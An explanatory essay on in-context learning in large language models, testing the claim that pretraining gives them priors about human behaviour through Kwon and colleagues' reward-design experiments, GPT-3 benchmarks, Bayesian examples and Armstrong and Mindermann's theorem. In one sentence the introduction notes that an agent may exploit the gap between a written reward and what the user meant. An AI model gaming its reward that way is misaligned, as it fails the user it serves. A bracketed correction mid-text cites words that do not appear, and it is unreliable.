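# In-context learning in large language models, and whether pretraining gives them prior knowledge of human behaviour

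## What the claim says and the ideas it relies on

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. People can give it a new task by typing a few worked examples before their question, without retraining it, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) argued that this should work even for learning what a particular person wants, because the scale of the training data makes the models "great in-context learners" and lets them capture "meaningful commonsense priors about human behavior". A prior is roughly what a learner expects before seeing any evidence, so on this account the models already expect certain things of people before they process a prompt.

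Kwon and colleagues address the practical problem of specifying a reward in reinforcement learning, where a program (an agent) improves by trial and error at earning a numerical reward that somebody has to supply. Their opening example is an agent that negotiates a salary on a person's behalf. A working mother who needs a living wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new hire who wants to stay on good terms with the firm may prefer a flexible one. It is hard to write "flexible" as a formula, and if the formula is only approximate, the agent may exploit the difference between what the user wrote and what she meant. The usual alternative is to learn the reward from labelled examples, but this takes many labels, and the labelling has to be repeated for each new user.

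They proposed showing a language model a few examples of the behaviour the user likes, then using its yes-or-no judgement of each of the agent's attempts as the reward. They tested this mainly on bargaining games. If a few examples are to be enough, something else has to make up for the missing data, and they name two candidates in their sentence.

### Pretraining, prompts and demonstrations

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. Each training step adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI pretrained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights,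 on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered web crawl, and the rest came from selected web pages, books and Wikipedia.

Pretraining text needs no labels, and much of it consists of people bargaining, complaining, making excuses and telling each other what they would have done. A network predicts the next word in those passages better if it has learned any regularity in how people behave. This is a reason to expect next-token prediction to yield some knowledge of people, but it is not evidence of how accurate that knowledge will be.

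Most of these networks are transformers. A transformer turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, calculating for each new text how much weight to give each earlier position. This is how an example near the top of a prompt can affect the answer at the bottom. After the last layer, the transformer uses the list at the final position to assign a probability to every possible next token.

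A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text, though not always in the way the user hoped. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often continued as if the sentence were a tweet and produced replies to it. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. The difference matters to the claim because Kwon and colleagues credit the scale of the training data, but the model they used, text-davinci-002, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had also tuned to follow instructions. Some of its apparent knowledge of people's wishes may have come from the people who wrote and rated the tuning examples.

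The text that a user gives the model is the prompt, and a demonstration is one worked input and output inside it. Here is a prompt for a puzzle from Brown and colleagues' tests, in which the letters of a word have moved round in a circle. The first line is their example and the others follow its pattern:

```
lyinevitab = inevitably
engard = garden
etmark = market
owwind =
```

The model continues the text, and if it has caught on it writes "window". With a handful of demonstrations like this the use is few-shot. With an instruction and no demonstrations it is zero-shot. In the notation of *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), slightly simplified, the answer *y* to a new input *x* is a draw from

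$$P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K, x)$$

where each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ is a demonstration and *K* is how many there are. *P* is the trained model's ordinary distribution over continuations. From one task to the next, only the text to the right of the bar changes.

In-context learning is doing a task specified by examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The examples are traditionally worked input-output pairs, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also counts cases like learning an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt. Because the weights don't change, the effect lasts only as long as the prompt. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare a deployed model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.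 Any expectations the model has about people in general must therefore already be in its weights, and it can learn about a new user only from the prompt.

### What the GPT-3 paper measured

The term "in-context learning" comes from Brown and colleagues. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-2, could already do tasks from a prompt alone, but poorly. It answered 4% of one set of factual questions correctly. The normal method in 2020 was fine-tuning, training the weights further on thousands of labelled examples for each task. Brown and colleagues asked whether making models larger could replace fine-tuning. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and gave each the same tasks with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one, and with several, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

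Four of their tasks show how uneven the effect was. Each cell gives the percentage correct zero-shot and then few-shot.

| Task | 125 million weights | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 1.8 → 5.5 | 8.2 → 33.5 | 14.4 → 41.5 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 4.2 → 7.0 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 42.7 → 22.0 | 72.5 → 81.3 | 76.2 → 86.4 |
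| HellaSwag (how a story or set of instructions goes on) | 33.7 → 33.5 | 70.9 → 71.3 | 78.9 → 79.3 |

On WebQuestions, demonstrations added under 4 points for the smallest model and 27 for the largest. Brown and colleagues observed that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results "often" grows with size, and suggested that larger models may be better at learning from the prompt. TriviaQA was an exception, with a smaller gain at 175 billion weights than at 13 billion. On WebQuestions, the score roughly tripled for both the smallest and largest models, so the gain grew in points but not in proportion to the zero-shot score. On HellaSwag, the closest of the four benchmarks to a test of predicting what people do next, models of every size did about as well without demonstrations as with them.

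Demonstrations can show a model what form an answer should take. In the LAMBADA benchmark, the missing text is always a single word, but nothing in the passage indicates this, so a model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the few-shot version as fill-in-the-blank, so that the examples showed that the answer was one word. This raised the largest model's score by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by 20.

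The figures above don't look like evidence of a threshold, since the 13-billion-weight model gained 25 points on WebQuestions, nearly as much as the model thirteen times its size. Later accounts sometimes describe one, however. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the first appearance of in-context learning at around 100 billion weights, with the boundary shrinking since.

[Correction: the words "to me-free eyes" in the last sentence are a slip. It should read "The figures above don't look like a threshold".]

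Demonstrations still help newer models. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model solved 40.8% of a set of held-out problems from the bare prompt and 67.4% with sixteen worked solutions. But the phrase "Let's think step by step", with no examples, raised the score to 59.0%, about two thirds of the gain from the worked solutions. Much of the benefit of worked examples may come from bringing out an ability the model already had.

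Brown and colleagues saw this difficulty but could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training. They thought the answer probably varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned translation in pretraining, but the letter puzzles looked more like fresh learning. On the puzzle shown above, its score rose from about 4% with no demonstrations to 22% with one and 38% with a hundred. Such puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, though they could not rule this out. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) still lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to explain with a single theory.

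The answer affects how to interpret Kwon and colleagues' paper. If demonstrations mainly help a model recognise something it already has, then learning in context and having a prior are nearly the same ability, and how well the model does depends on how good its prior is. But if the model can acquire a new rule from the prompt, it might learn a person's wishes even if its initial expectations are quite poor.

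### Priors about facts, conduct and wishes

A prior is the set of probabilities a learner gives to the possible answers before seeing the examples at hand. A shoe-shop assistant has a prior about a customer he has never met. He expects her to want two matching shoes, to prefer paying less, and to care whether the shoes hurt. When she says "these pinch", he fetches a larger size rather than another colour. He needs only one remark because he had already ruled out most of what she could have meant. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising these probabilities in light of evidence.

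"Human behavior" covers several kinds of expectation, which the Ultimatum Game, one of Kwon and colleagues' test cases, illustrates. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Under these rules, a responder loses money by rejecting any offer above zero, so a player who cared only about money would accept it. Studies of actual behavior show that real people turn down offers they find unfair. Individuals also differ in what they want. Kwon and colleagues imagine a student who rejects anything under 30% and a wealthier person who rejects anything under 60%. Both would turn down an offer of 25%, so a model given only that refusal cannot distinguish between them from the example and has to rely on prior expectations about what people like them want.

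A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, which shows a gap in its expectations about facts. It had some strong expectations about people, including a gender bias. When they gave it openings like "The detective was a", 83% of the 388 occupations they tested were more likely to be followed by a male word than a female one. Adding "competent" before the occupation made most of them lean further towards male words. The model learned these priors from what people write about each other, so they can be strong, and even "commonsense", without being accurate.

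### Three claims in one sentence

The explanation contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

The claim relies partly on the idea that the models learn well in context. Evidence against this would be that demonstrations leave accuracy unchanged, or that a simple statistical learner does as well from the same few examples. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With a hundred, it reversed the letters of a word correctly less than 1% of the time. In-context learning works for many tasks but fails for some, so success on a letter puzzle is weak evidence that a model can learn somebody's negotiating style.

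Another idea is that the models' expectations about people are accurate. To test this, researchers would compare predictions made before the model is given any examples from a person with records of what real people did or said they wanted. A systematic gap between the two would count against the idea, as would predictions no better than always guessing the most common answer. The expectations also have to reflect roughly how much people differ, not just the average, because Kwon and colleagues' method has to serve both the working mother and the new hire.

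The last claim is that these expectations are why a few examples suffice. It could be false even if the other two are true. GPT-3 improved a great deal on the letter puzzles, where knowing about people is no help, so quick learning from a prompt doesn't require a prior about human behaviour. A good test would be to give the same model examples from different people. If the claim is true, a few examples should be enough for the model to learn what someone with ordinary preferences wants, but too few for someone with strange ones, such as a responder who rejects every offer that is an even number of dollars. If the model learned both people's preferences equally fast, that would be evidence against the claim.

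Increasing a model's size may improve both its in-context learning and its expectations about human behaviour without either causing the other, so comparing large models with small ones gives limited evidence of a causal link. Kwon and colleagues' wording is consistent with this, since they describe both as effects of the scale of the data. Brown and colleagues did not vary that scale. They trained all eight of their models on 300 billion tokens and varied the number of weights.

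## The 2023 experiments behind the claim

Kwon and colleagues tested whether their method worked. The sentence about commonsense priors explains why they expected it to, but none of their experiments tests that explanation separately. The prompts they printed are still useful evidence because they show what the model had to work out and what it could read in the prompt. The model, text-davinci-002, is long superseded, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

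### From a yes or no to a reward

Kwon and colleagues call the language model's judgement a proxy reward, because it stands in for a hand-written reward function. Others took up the idea, and *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists designing rewards as one of four jobs that researchers give language models in reinforcement learning.

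The user writes her part of the prompt once, before training starts. After each of the agent's attempts, a program assembles the full prompt from four pieces of text: a description of the task ($\rho_1$), the user's examples or description of what she wants ($\rho_2$), an account of what the agent has just done ($\rho_3$), and a question asking whether that behaviour fits her wishes ($\rho_4$). The reward is

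$$r = g(\mathrm{LLM}(\rho_1, \rho_2, \rho_3, \rho_4))$$

where LLM(…) is the text that the model returns, and *g* is a short program that looks for "Yes" or "No" in it and outputs 1 or 0.

Suppose the agent, Alice, has just bargained with Bob, and the user wants a versatile negotiator. The program writes out the bargaining as text and puts it in the language model's prompt, along with a question about whether Alice was versatile. If the model outputs "No", Alice's reward is 0. The reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts Alice's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and she negotiates again. In the two simpler tasks, Kwon and colleagues saved money by collecting the model's answers in advance and using them as the rewards.

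The experiments measured how often the model's reward was correct (labelling accuracy) and how often the trained agent then did what the user wanted (agent accuracy). Both measures need a right answer, so most of the experiments used invented users who follow an exact rule, such as rejecting any offer under 30%.

| Task | Labels: baseline | Labels: language model | Agents: baseline | Agents: language model | Agents: true reward |
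|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

The last column shows agents trained on the invented user's actual rule. In the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal, the baseline is a small neural network trained from scratch, with supervised learning, on the same examples that appear in the language model's prompt. The matrix games involve no examples, so their baseline is the same language model without any statement of what the user wants. Kwon and colleagues' headline figure, an average gain of 35 points in agent accuracy, combines these two different comparisons.

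### The Ultimatum Game

The agent plays the responder, who accepts or rejects a proposed split. Kwon and colleagues invented five users. One rejects any offer below 30% of the money, and another rejects any offer below 60%. Two others reject unfair offers only if they would get less than a set amount, $10 for one and $100 for the other. The fifth rejects everything except an equal split. The prompt contained either ten randomly generated offers, each with a yes-or-no label, or one of the ten with a short explanation. The model then had to label 50 other offers.

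With ten examples, the language model and the small network did about equally well. Kwon and colleagues did not find this surprising, since ten labelled offers are enough to locate a simple cut-off. With one example and an explanation, the model stayed accurate while the network got worse. When they removed the explanation, the model's labelling accuracy fell by about 32 points and its agents' accuracy by about 29.

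The explanation that Kwon and colleagues printed contains most of the answer. The pot is 10 dollars, the user wants at least 30%, and the explanation is that the responder should reject the offer because he gets 22 cents, which is less than 3 dollars. The prompt therefore includes the cut-off in dollars, although it doesn't state a 30% rule, and Kwon and colleagues write that they never explicitly mention the user's true objective in it. Someone who knew nothing about people could label the other 50 offers by comparing each with 3 dollars. The result is good evidence that the model can apply a rule given in its prompt, which requires no prior knowledge of human behaviour.

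The single example without an explanation comes closer to testing the prior, because the model has to guess what kind of person would refuse that offer. Taking 32 points from 91% leaves about 60%, which is no better than the network's 67%. The comparison is rough because Kwon and colleagues do not say which prompts their averages cover, but it gives no sign that the model's expectations about people made one unexplained example enough.

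The example was nearly useless to the model because Kwon and colleagues used the same offers for the 30% and 60% users, both of whom would refuse 22 cents out of 10 dollars. Without the explanation, the model can only rely on any prior it has about people in general, which should help with the more typical user. In experiments, people accept most offers of around 40%, so a 30% cut-off is fairly ordinary, while someone with a 60% cut-off rejects even an equal split and gets nothing.

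If the model relied on a human prior, it should have learned the 30% rule more easily than the 60% rule. Kwon and colleagues plotted results for low and high cut-offs, but their written results give only averages and never compare the two users. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. When the prompts include an explanation, both can contain the cut-off, so the model has little need for a prior. The two users also reject different shares of a random set of offers, so a learner that always gives the same answer would score differently on each. Both the model and the network labelled every offer correctly for the user who accepts only an equal split, probably because random splits are almost never exactly equal and "reject" is therefore nearly always right.

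The prompt also gives some help with human motives, since the printed version describes a desirable outcome as one in which the responder "punishes P1's selfish behavior" (P1 is the proposer). The model therefore doesn't need to have learned from pretraining that people punish unfairness at their own expense. When the researchers removed the opening description, which names the game and gives its rules, accuracy rose by 8 points with one explained example and fell by about 4 with ten unexplained examples. If the model were drawing heavily on what it had read about how people play this game, one might expect accuracy to fall in both cases, though the examples still described the offers and the punishment.

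Language models may still have expectations about the game. The review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) reports that Aher and colleagues found the models' decisions in the game close to human trends. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested on related sharing games favoured equal splits, and they estimated a stronger dislike of inequality than people usually show. But a model can compare 79 cents with 3 dollars without such expectations.

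### Matrix games

Here Kwon and colleagues asked whether the model needed any examples if the user's wish was a well-known concept. They used four textbook matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In each game, two players each choose between two actions, which gives four possible outcomes. In their version of Chicken, the players' rewards in the four outcomes are 2 and 2, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, and 0 and 0.

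The prompt listed the outcomes without naming the game and asked which of them met one of four goals:

- **Total welfare:** the highest sum of the two rewards.
- **Equality:** the same reward for both players.
- **Rawlsian fairness** (after the philosopher John Rawls): the highest reward for whoever gets least.
- **Pareto-optimality:** neither player could get more without the other getting less.

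In Chicken, the outcomes are equal when both players get 2 or both get 0, but only the outcome where both get 2 is fair in Rawls's sense. The model needs only the definitions and arithmetic to find every answer.

The model scored 61%, against 19% when the prompt asked only which options the players should select. Random guessing would score nearly as well as that baseline, between 8% and 17% depending on the goal, so the comparison shows only that the model does better when told what someone wants. A single wrong outcome in an answer reduced its score to zero. The agents' task was easier because they needed to find only one correct outcome. They were always right for total welfare and equality, and right 75% of the time for the other two goals.

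Kwon and colleagues also had the model define each goal before answering. It got three definitions right and Rawlsian fairness partly right, so it must have made many of its errors when applying the definitions.

The researchers then scrambled the games, changing which rewards went with which pair of actions. The arithmetic stayed the same, but the benefit of stating the goal fell from 48 points to 36. They suspected that the model had seen the games in their usual layout during training. If they are right, pretraining did supply useful prior knowledge, but it was knowledge of game theory textbooks, which is weak support for a claim about human behaviour. The score may also be slightly inflated, because they tuned the wording of the prompt on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four test games.

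### DealOrNoDeal

The third task is closest to the salary negotiation in the paper's introduction. Alice and Bob divide books, hats and balls, and each has private values for the items. An agent can earn at most 10 points, and both agents get nothing if they fail to agree. A negotiation can run to 100 steps, so the model has to judge behaviour over the whole exchange.

Kwon and colleagues defined four negotiating styles by exact rules, and trained an Alice for each using the model's rewards. The agents did behave differently:

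| Style | Rule that defines it | Alice's points minus Bob's | Share of Alice's moves that were unique | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Keeps making the same proposal | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

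The language model was given three example negotiations for each style. It labelled 90% of new negotiations correctly, compared with 50% for the supervised network, and agents trained on its labels came within 4 points of those trained on the true reward. For the versatile style, the network was about as accurate as the language model, but only because it answered "no" 96% of the time and most of the negotiations were not versatile. The agent trained on the network's labels was therefore almost never rewarded for being versatile, so it had little to learn from and did much worse than the language model's agent.

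Each example again came with an explanation. For a stubborn Alice, it is that she "repeatedly suggested the same proposal", which is the rule in the table. These explanations are close to definitions of the styles, although Kwon and colleagues stress that they gave the model only examples.

The researchers tested how much each part of the prompt mattered for the stubborn style. The original prompt gave 97% labelling accuracy, compared with 58% for the network. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms gave an average of 91%, and using other example negotiations gave 93%. Changing the explanations lowered accuracy the most, to an average of 79% across good explanations, poor ones and none at all.

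Every version of the prompt, including the one without explanations, beat the network. This is probably the paper's best evidence that prior knowledge helped, since the word "stubborn" already means something to a language model, and the network never saw the word. Still, knowing what a word means is only a small part of knowing how people behave. The average for the synonyms was also high, even though one of them was "froward", which few people use. Kwon and colleagues did not try a made-up word, or a word that contradicted the labels, such as "generous" for an Alice who never gives way. Either test would have helped show how much the model got from the word and how much from the examples.

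To estimate how much data the method saves, the researchers kept adding labelled negotiations to the network's training set. The network needed hundreds more to match the language model's performance with three. This greatly reduces the work for anyone who has to collect the labels. But the network began with random weights and had to learn which features of a negotiation matter, even for a rule as simple as whether Alice got more points than Bob. The difference therefore reflects everything the language model started with, and expectations about people are only one part of that.

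### Ten real users

The invented users all follow tidy rules, so Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot study with ten people. Each person chose a negotiating style, either one of the four above or one of their own, such as "polite", "considerate" or "ambitious". They then looked through ten negotiations and picked three, including at least one that showed the style and at least one that did not. They labelled each yes or no and briefly explained why.

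For each person, the researchers trained one agent on these examples and another on the same examples with the yes and no labels swapped. People then rated how well each agent matched what they wanted, on a scale from 1 to 5. The agent in their chosen style averaged 3.72, and the opposite agent averaged 1.56. The study had only ten participants, but the difference is large and statistically significant (p < 0.001).

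It shows that a few examples from a real person can shift an agent toward negotiating as that person would like. But the opposite agent is a weak comparison. An agent that negotiates as most people would like would have been a more informative one. The examples would have added little to the model's general expectations if people had rated that agent at 3.5, but a lot if they had rated it at 2.

When the labels were swapped, the model had to follow examples that conflicted with the ordinary meaning of "polite" in order to reward the opposite of politeness. The low ratings suggest that it did, and that its prior did not simply override the examples. But people may also give a low rating to an agent that is merely bad at negotiating. Kwon and colleagues could not measure the accuracy of the model's labels here because they had no exact rule for what each person wanted.

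### Separating knowledge of people from everything else

Unlike the language model, the supervised network could not process English, so it never received the explanations. It also lacked the language model's prior knowledge of people and earlier training in comparing numbers and following arguments. Kwon and colleagues point out that the network received its examples as structured data, which should have made its task easier. That is reasonable for reading the examples, but it doesn't make up for the missing explanations.

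No condition in the paper removes the model's knowledge of people while leaving its in-context learning intact. Such a condition could keep the form of the Ultimatum Game prompt but change the subject. The agent could sort parcels, with an explanation that a parcel weighs 0.22 kilograms, which is less than 3, and so should go back. If the model did as well with parcels as with offers, expectations about people would not explain why one example was enough. The prompts printed in the paper make this result seem likely for the Ultimatum Game. The result is harder to guess for a style like "considerate", where a user's explanation may leave more unsaid.

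The experiments also included a smaller model, GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. Its labels were about 15 points less accurate than GPT-3's and about 24 points more accurate than the supervised network's. But agents trained on GPT-2's rewards did 49 points worse than those trained on GPT-3's, and slightly worse than those trained on the network's. So a much smaller model could make good use of the prompts, though its labels were not reliable enough to train an agent well. Like other comparisons of large and small models, this one can't show which of the larger model's abilities made the difference.

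The two models also differ in how OpenAI trained them. GPT-2 is a base model, while OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers that people wrote and on model outputs that human raters had given 7 out of 7. This description comes from OpenAI, relayed in a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to another comment, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that those outputs came from a mix of earlier models, with probably very few from base models. The post corrected many people's assumption that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well with a second model trained to predict human ratings.

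This later training gave the model practice at answering questions in the expected form, and may also have taught it something about what people want. GPT-2's advantage over the network shows that some of the benefit in labelling does not depend on this training. It is unknown how much of GPT-3's further improvement does.

A commenter on the same post suggested comparing text-davinci-002 with davinci, the base version of GPT-3. Running Kwon and colleagues' prompts on both would have been a sensible but imperfect check. OpenAI later classed text-davinci-002 as GPT-3.5, so the two models may have differed in more than their tuning.

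## Theory: how prior knowledge makes a few examples enough

Probability theory can in principle separate some factors that Kwon and colleagues' experiments could not. It shows exactly what a prior adds to a few examples, and therefore what results researchers should expect if a language model has a prior about people and uses it.

### Bayes' rule for a prompt

Suppose the examples in a prompt could have come from any of several tasks. A task here can be as narrow as "label these offers the way a person who refuses less than 30% would". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task once the learner has seen the prompt:

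$$p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{task})\; p(\text{task})}{p(\text{prompt})}$$

The prior is *p*(task). The likelihood, *p*(prompt | task), is how probable these examples would be if that were the task. Dividing by the denominator makes the results, called the posterior, add up to 1.

An ideal learner doesn't then bet everything on the most probable task. It works out what each task implies for the new question (the query) and weights the answers by the posterior:

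$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{query})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive. Pretraining could add knowledge of people to it through the prior weights, which reflect how common each kind of person is, and through the list of tasks and what each implies. Knowing how stubborn negotiators behave is useful even to a learner that doesn't know how many negotiators are stubborn. Kwon and colleagues' phrase "commonsense priors" could cover both kinds of knowledge.

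### One refused offer

In a simple model of the Ultimatum Game, each responder rejects all offers below a personal threshold of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the money. A flat learner gives the nine thresholds equal prior probability. A human-like learner gives 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.13 to the thresholds from 10% to 50%, and 0.005 to each higher one. These weights are invented, but they fit the finding that people accept most offers of around 40%.

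The responder now refuses 25%. This rules out thresholds of 10% and 20% and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. Would she also refuse 45%? The flat learner has seven equally likely thresholds left, and five of them imply a refusal, so it says 5/7, or 71%. For the human-like learner, the remaining weights add up to 0.65 and those from 50% upwards to 0.15, which gives 23%. The same arithmetic works for other offers:

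| Next offer | Flat learner: chance of refusal | Human-like learner: chance of refusal | Person with a 30% threshold | Person with a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 86% | 54% | accepts | refuses |
| 45% | 71% | 23% | accepts | refuses |
| 55% | 57% | 3% | accepts | refuses |
| 65% | 43% | 2% | accepts | accepts |

After one example, the human-like learner is right about the person with the 30% threshold except at the 35% offer, where its prediction is close to 50/50. The flat learner is wrong about this person on three of the four offers. The flat learner does better on the person with the 60% threshold. It favours the correct response to every offer, while the human-like learner is wrong about the 45% offer and badly wrong about the 55% offer.

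After a second example, in which the 60% person refuses 45% as well, the human-like learner still puts the chance that she refuses 55% at only 13%, while the flat learner puts it at 80%. The human-like learner rules out ordinary thresholds only after she refuses 55% too. From then on the two learners agree exactly, because both give equal weight to the four remaining thresholds. So a learner with a good prior needs fewer examples for typical people but more for unusual ones.

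That penalty has a limit. Log loss, a standard score for predictions, is −log₂ of the probability the learner gave to what actually happened. However many offers the learner sees, its total log loss for a person whose threshold had prior weight *w* cannot exceed log₂(1/*w*) bits. For the 30% person, the limit is 3.2 bits with the flat prior and 1.7 with the human-like one. For the 60% person, it is 3.2 bits with the flat prior and 7.6 with the human-like one.

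Averages over users can hide all of this. Kwon and colleagues' single offer of 22 cents out of 10 dollars falls below all nine thresholds, so neither learner would learn anything from it. Each would have to label new offers using only its prior, and the best cut-off would be 30% for the human-like learner and 50% for the one with a flat prior.

If offers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the human-like learner labels 100% of them correctly for the 30% user and 70% for the 60% user. The flat learner scores 80% and 90%. Both average 85%, so telling which learner had the human-like prior requires separate scores for each user.

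Even the flat learner has substantial prior knowledge of people, because it assumes that anyone who refuses 25% will refuse 15% too. A learner that treated every pattern of acceptances and refusals as equally likely would still give a 50% chance of acceptance to every offer it had not seen. But the responder who rejects even numbers of dollars fits none of the nine thresholds, so the flat learner gives her pattern a prior probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise.

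*A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* (Liu, Tang and Huang, 2026) presents the extreme case, a theory with no prior weights. Pretraining fixes a family of answer rules, and the model uses the demonstrations only to estimate the family's unknown parameters, choosing the values that make the demonstrations most probable. With many demonstrations, the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. For a common class of rules, when the demonstrations are about as informative as the query, the error is roughly *K*/(2*n*), where *K* is the number of unknown parameters. A model could therefore learn a person's rule quickly because the family has few unknown parameters, even without any expectation about which rules are common.

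### From what people do to what they want

The threshold example involves predicting behaviour, which is easier than inferring preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never determine an agent's preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a planner *p*, which is how she turns wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only π, and π is compatible with any *R*, because there is always at least one planner that turns *R* into π, namely the one that produces π regardless of the reward. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows π perfectly.

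The responder who refuses an offer of 25% may care about fairness and act on it. She may instead care only about money and play badly, or even want to be poor and play rather well.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward, and found three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

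- She wants nothing, and simply does what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the worst action.

Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce π, and each of these adds only a few lines to that. A sensible account has to add much more, such as how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. This last claim is a conjecture, which they support with evidence from psychology but do not prove. Another of their results holds without it. If you reverse the sign of both the wants and the planner, the conduct stays the same and the program is hardly longer, so you cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the exact opposite. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

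It is also unclear whether language models favour simple explanations. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked seven models to explain observations about made-up creatures. In complicated cases, the models often gave explanations that fitted the facts but weren't the simplest. This makes them a poor match for the ideal learner in the theorem, but a weaker preference for simplicity doesn't give them the right assumptions about people.

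Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the missing beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge each other's motives and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Kwon and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem. The language model has to predict which behaviour the user would label "yes", and labelling is itself something she does. The problem returns when she labels something by mistake, or when the agent does something she would have misjudged, because predicting her label is then not the same as serving her wishes.

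Armstrong later proposed a way around the theorem in a post, *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had questioned the theorem's practical importance by pointing to a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed, but added that he had himself tried to lose to his young daughter and sometimes failed. The two cases differ in context, and he argued that language models have learned how people interpret such contexts from their training text.

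He gave GPT-3 two prompts in which Kasparov makes the same weak move. In one, Kasparov is playing Deep Blue for $700,000, and the model answered that he definitely wanted to win. In the other, he is playing his daughter, and the model answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

This is a weak test because the second prompt states that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter to play. That reveals much of the motive, just as Kwon and colleagues' explanations revealed the cut-off. The model did have to connect encouraging a child with caring less about winning, a link the prompt did not state. A harder test would leave out the motive and compare the model's answers with those of many human judges.

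One commenter on the post got the same results from text-davinci-003, a tuned version of GPT-3, but a wide range of unhelpful answers from the base model, davinci. As with text-davinci-002, it is unclear how much the tuning contributed. Another commenter pointed out that text seldom describes accurately the goal behind an action. They suggested having the model predict behaviour from a stated goal, which text describes better, and then working backwards to find the goals that fit.

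Even if the models have absorbed these assumptions, it is unclear whose they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Pretraining text would contain both kinds of explanation, in proportion to how much each group writes. Armstrong's proposal plausibly explains where a machine could get assumptions that people recognise as reasonable, but it doesn't establish that those assumptions are true of a given person. He accepts that the theorem still stands.

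### Why a text predictor might infer tasks

The best-known argument for why training on next tokens would produce something like Bayes' rule comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. It starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such a text well, a model has to infer from the opening what kind of text it is, which Xie and colleagues call its hidden concept. When a prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" and then names Marie Curie, the same inference leads the model to predict "Polish", even though nobody has trained it to learn from examples.

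In their mathematical version, each document begins with a concept θ drawn from a prior *p*(θ). The concept sets the probabilities in a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. A prompt consists of *n* independent examples that share one concept, θ*, with a separator such as a line break between them.

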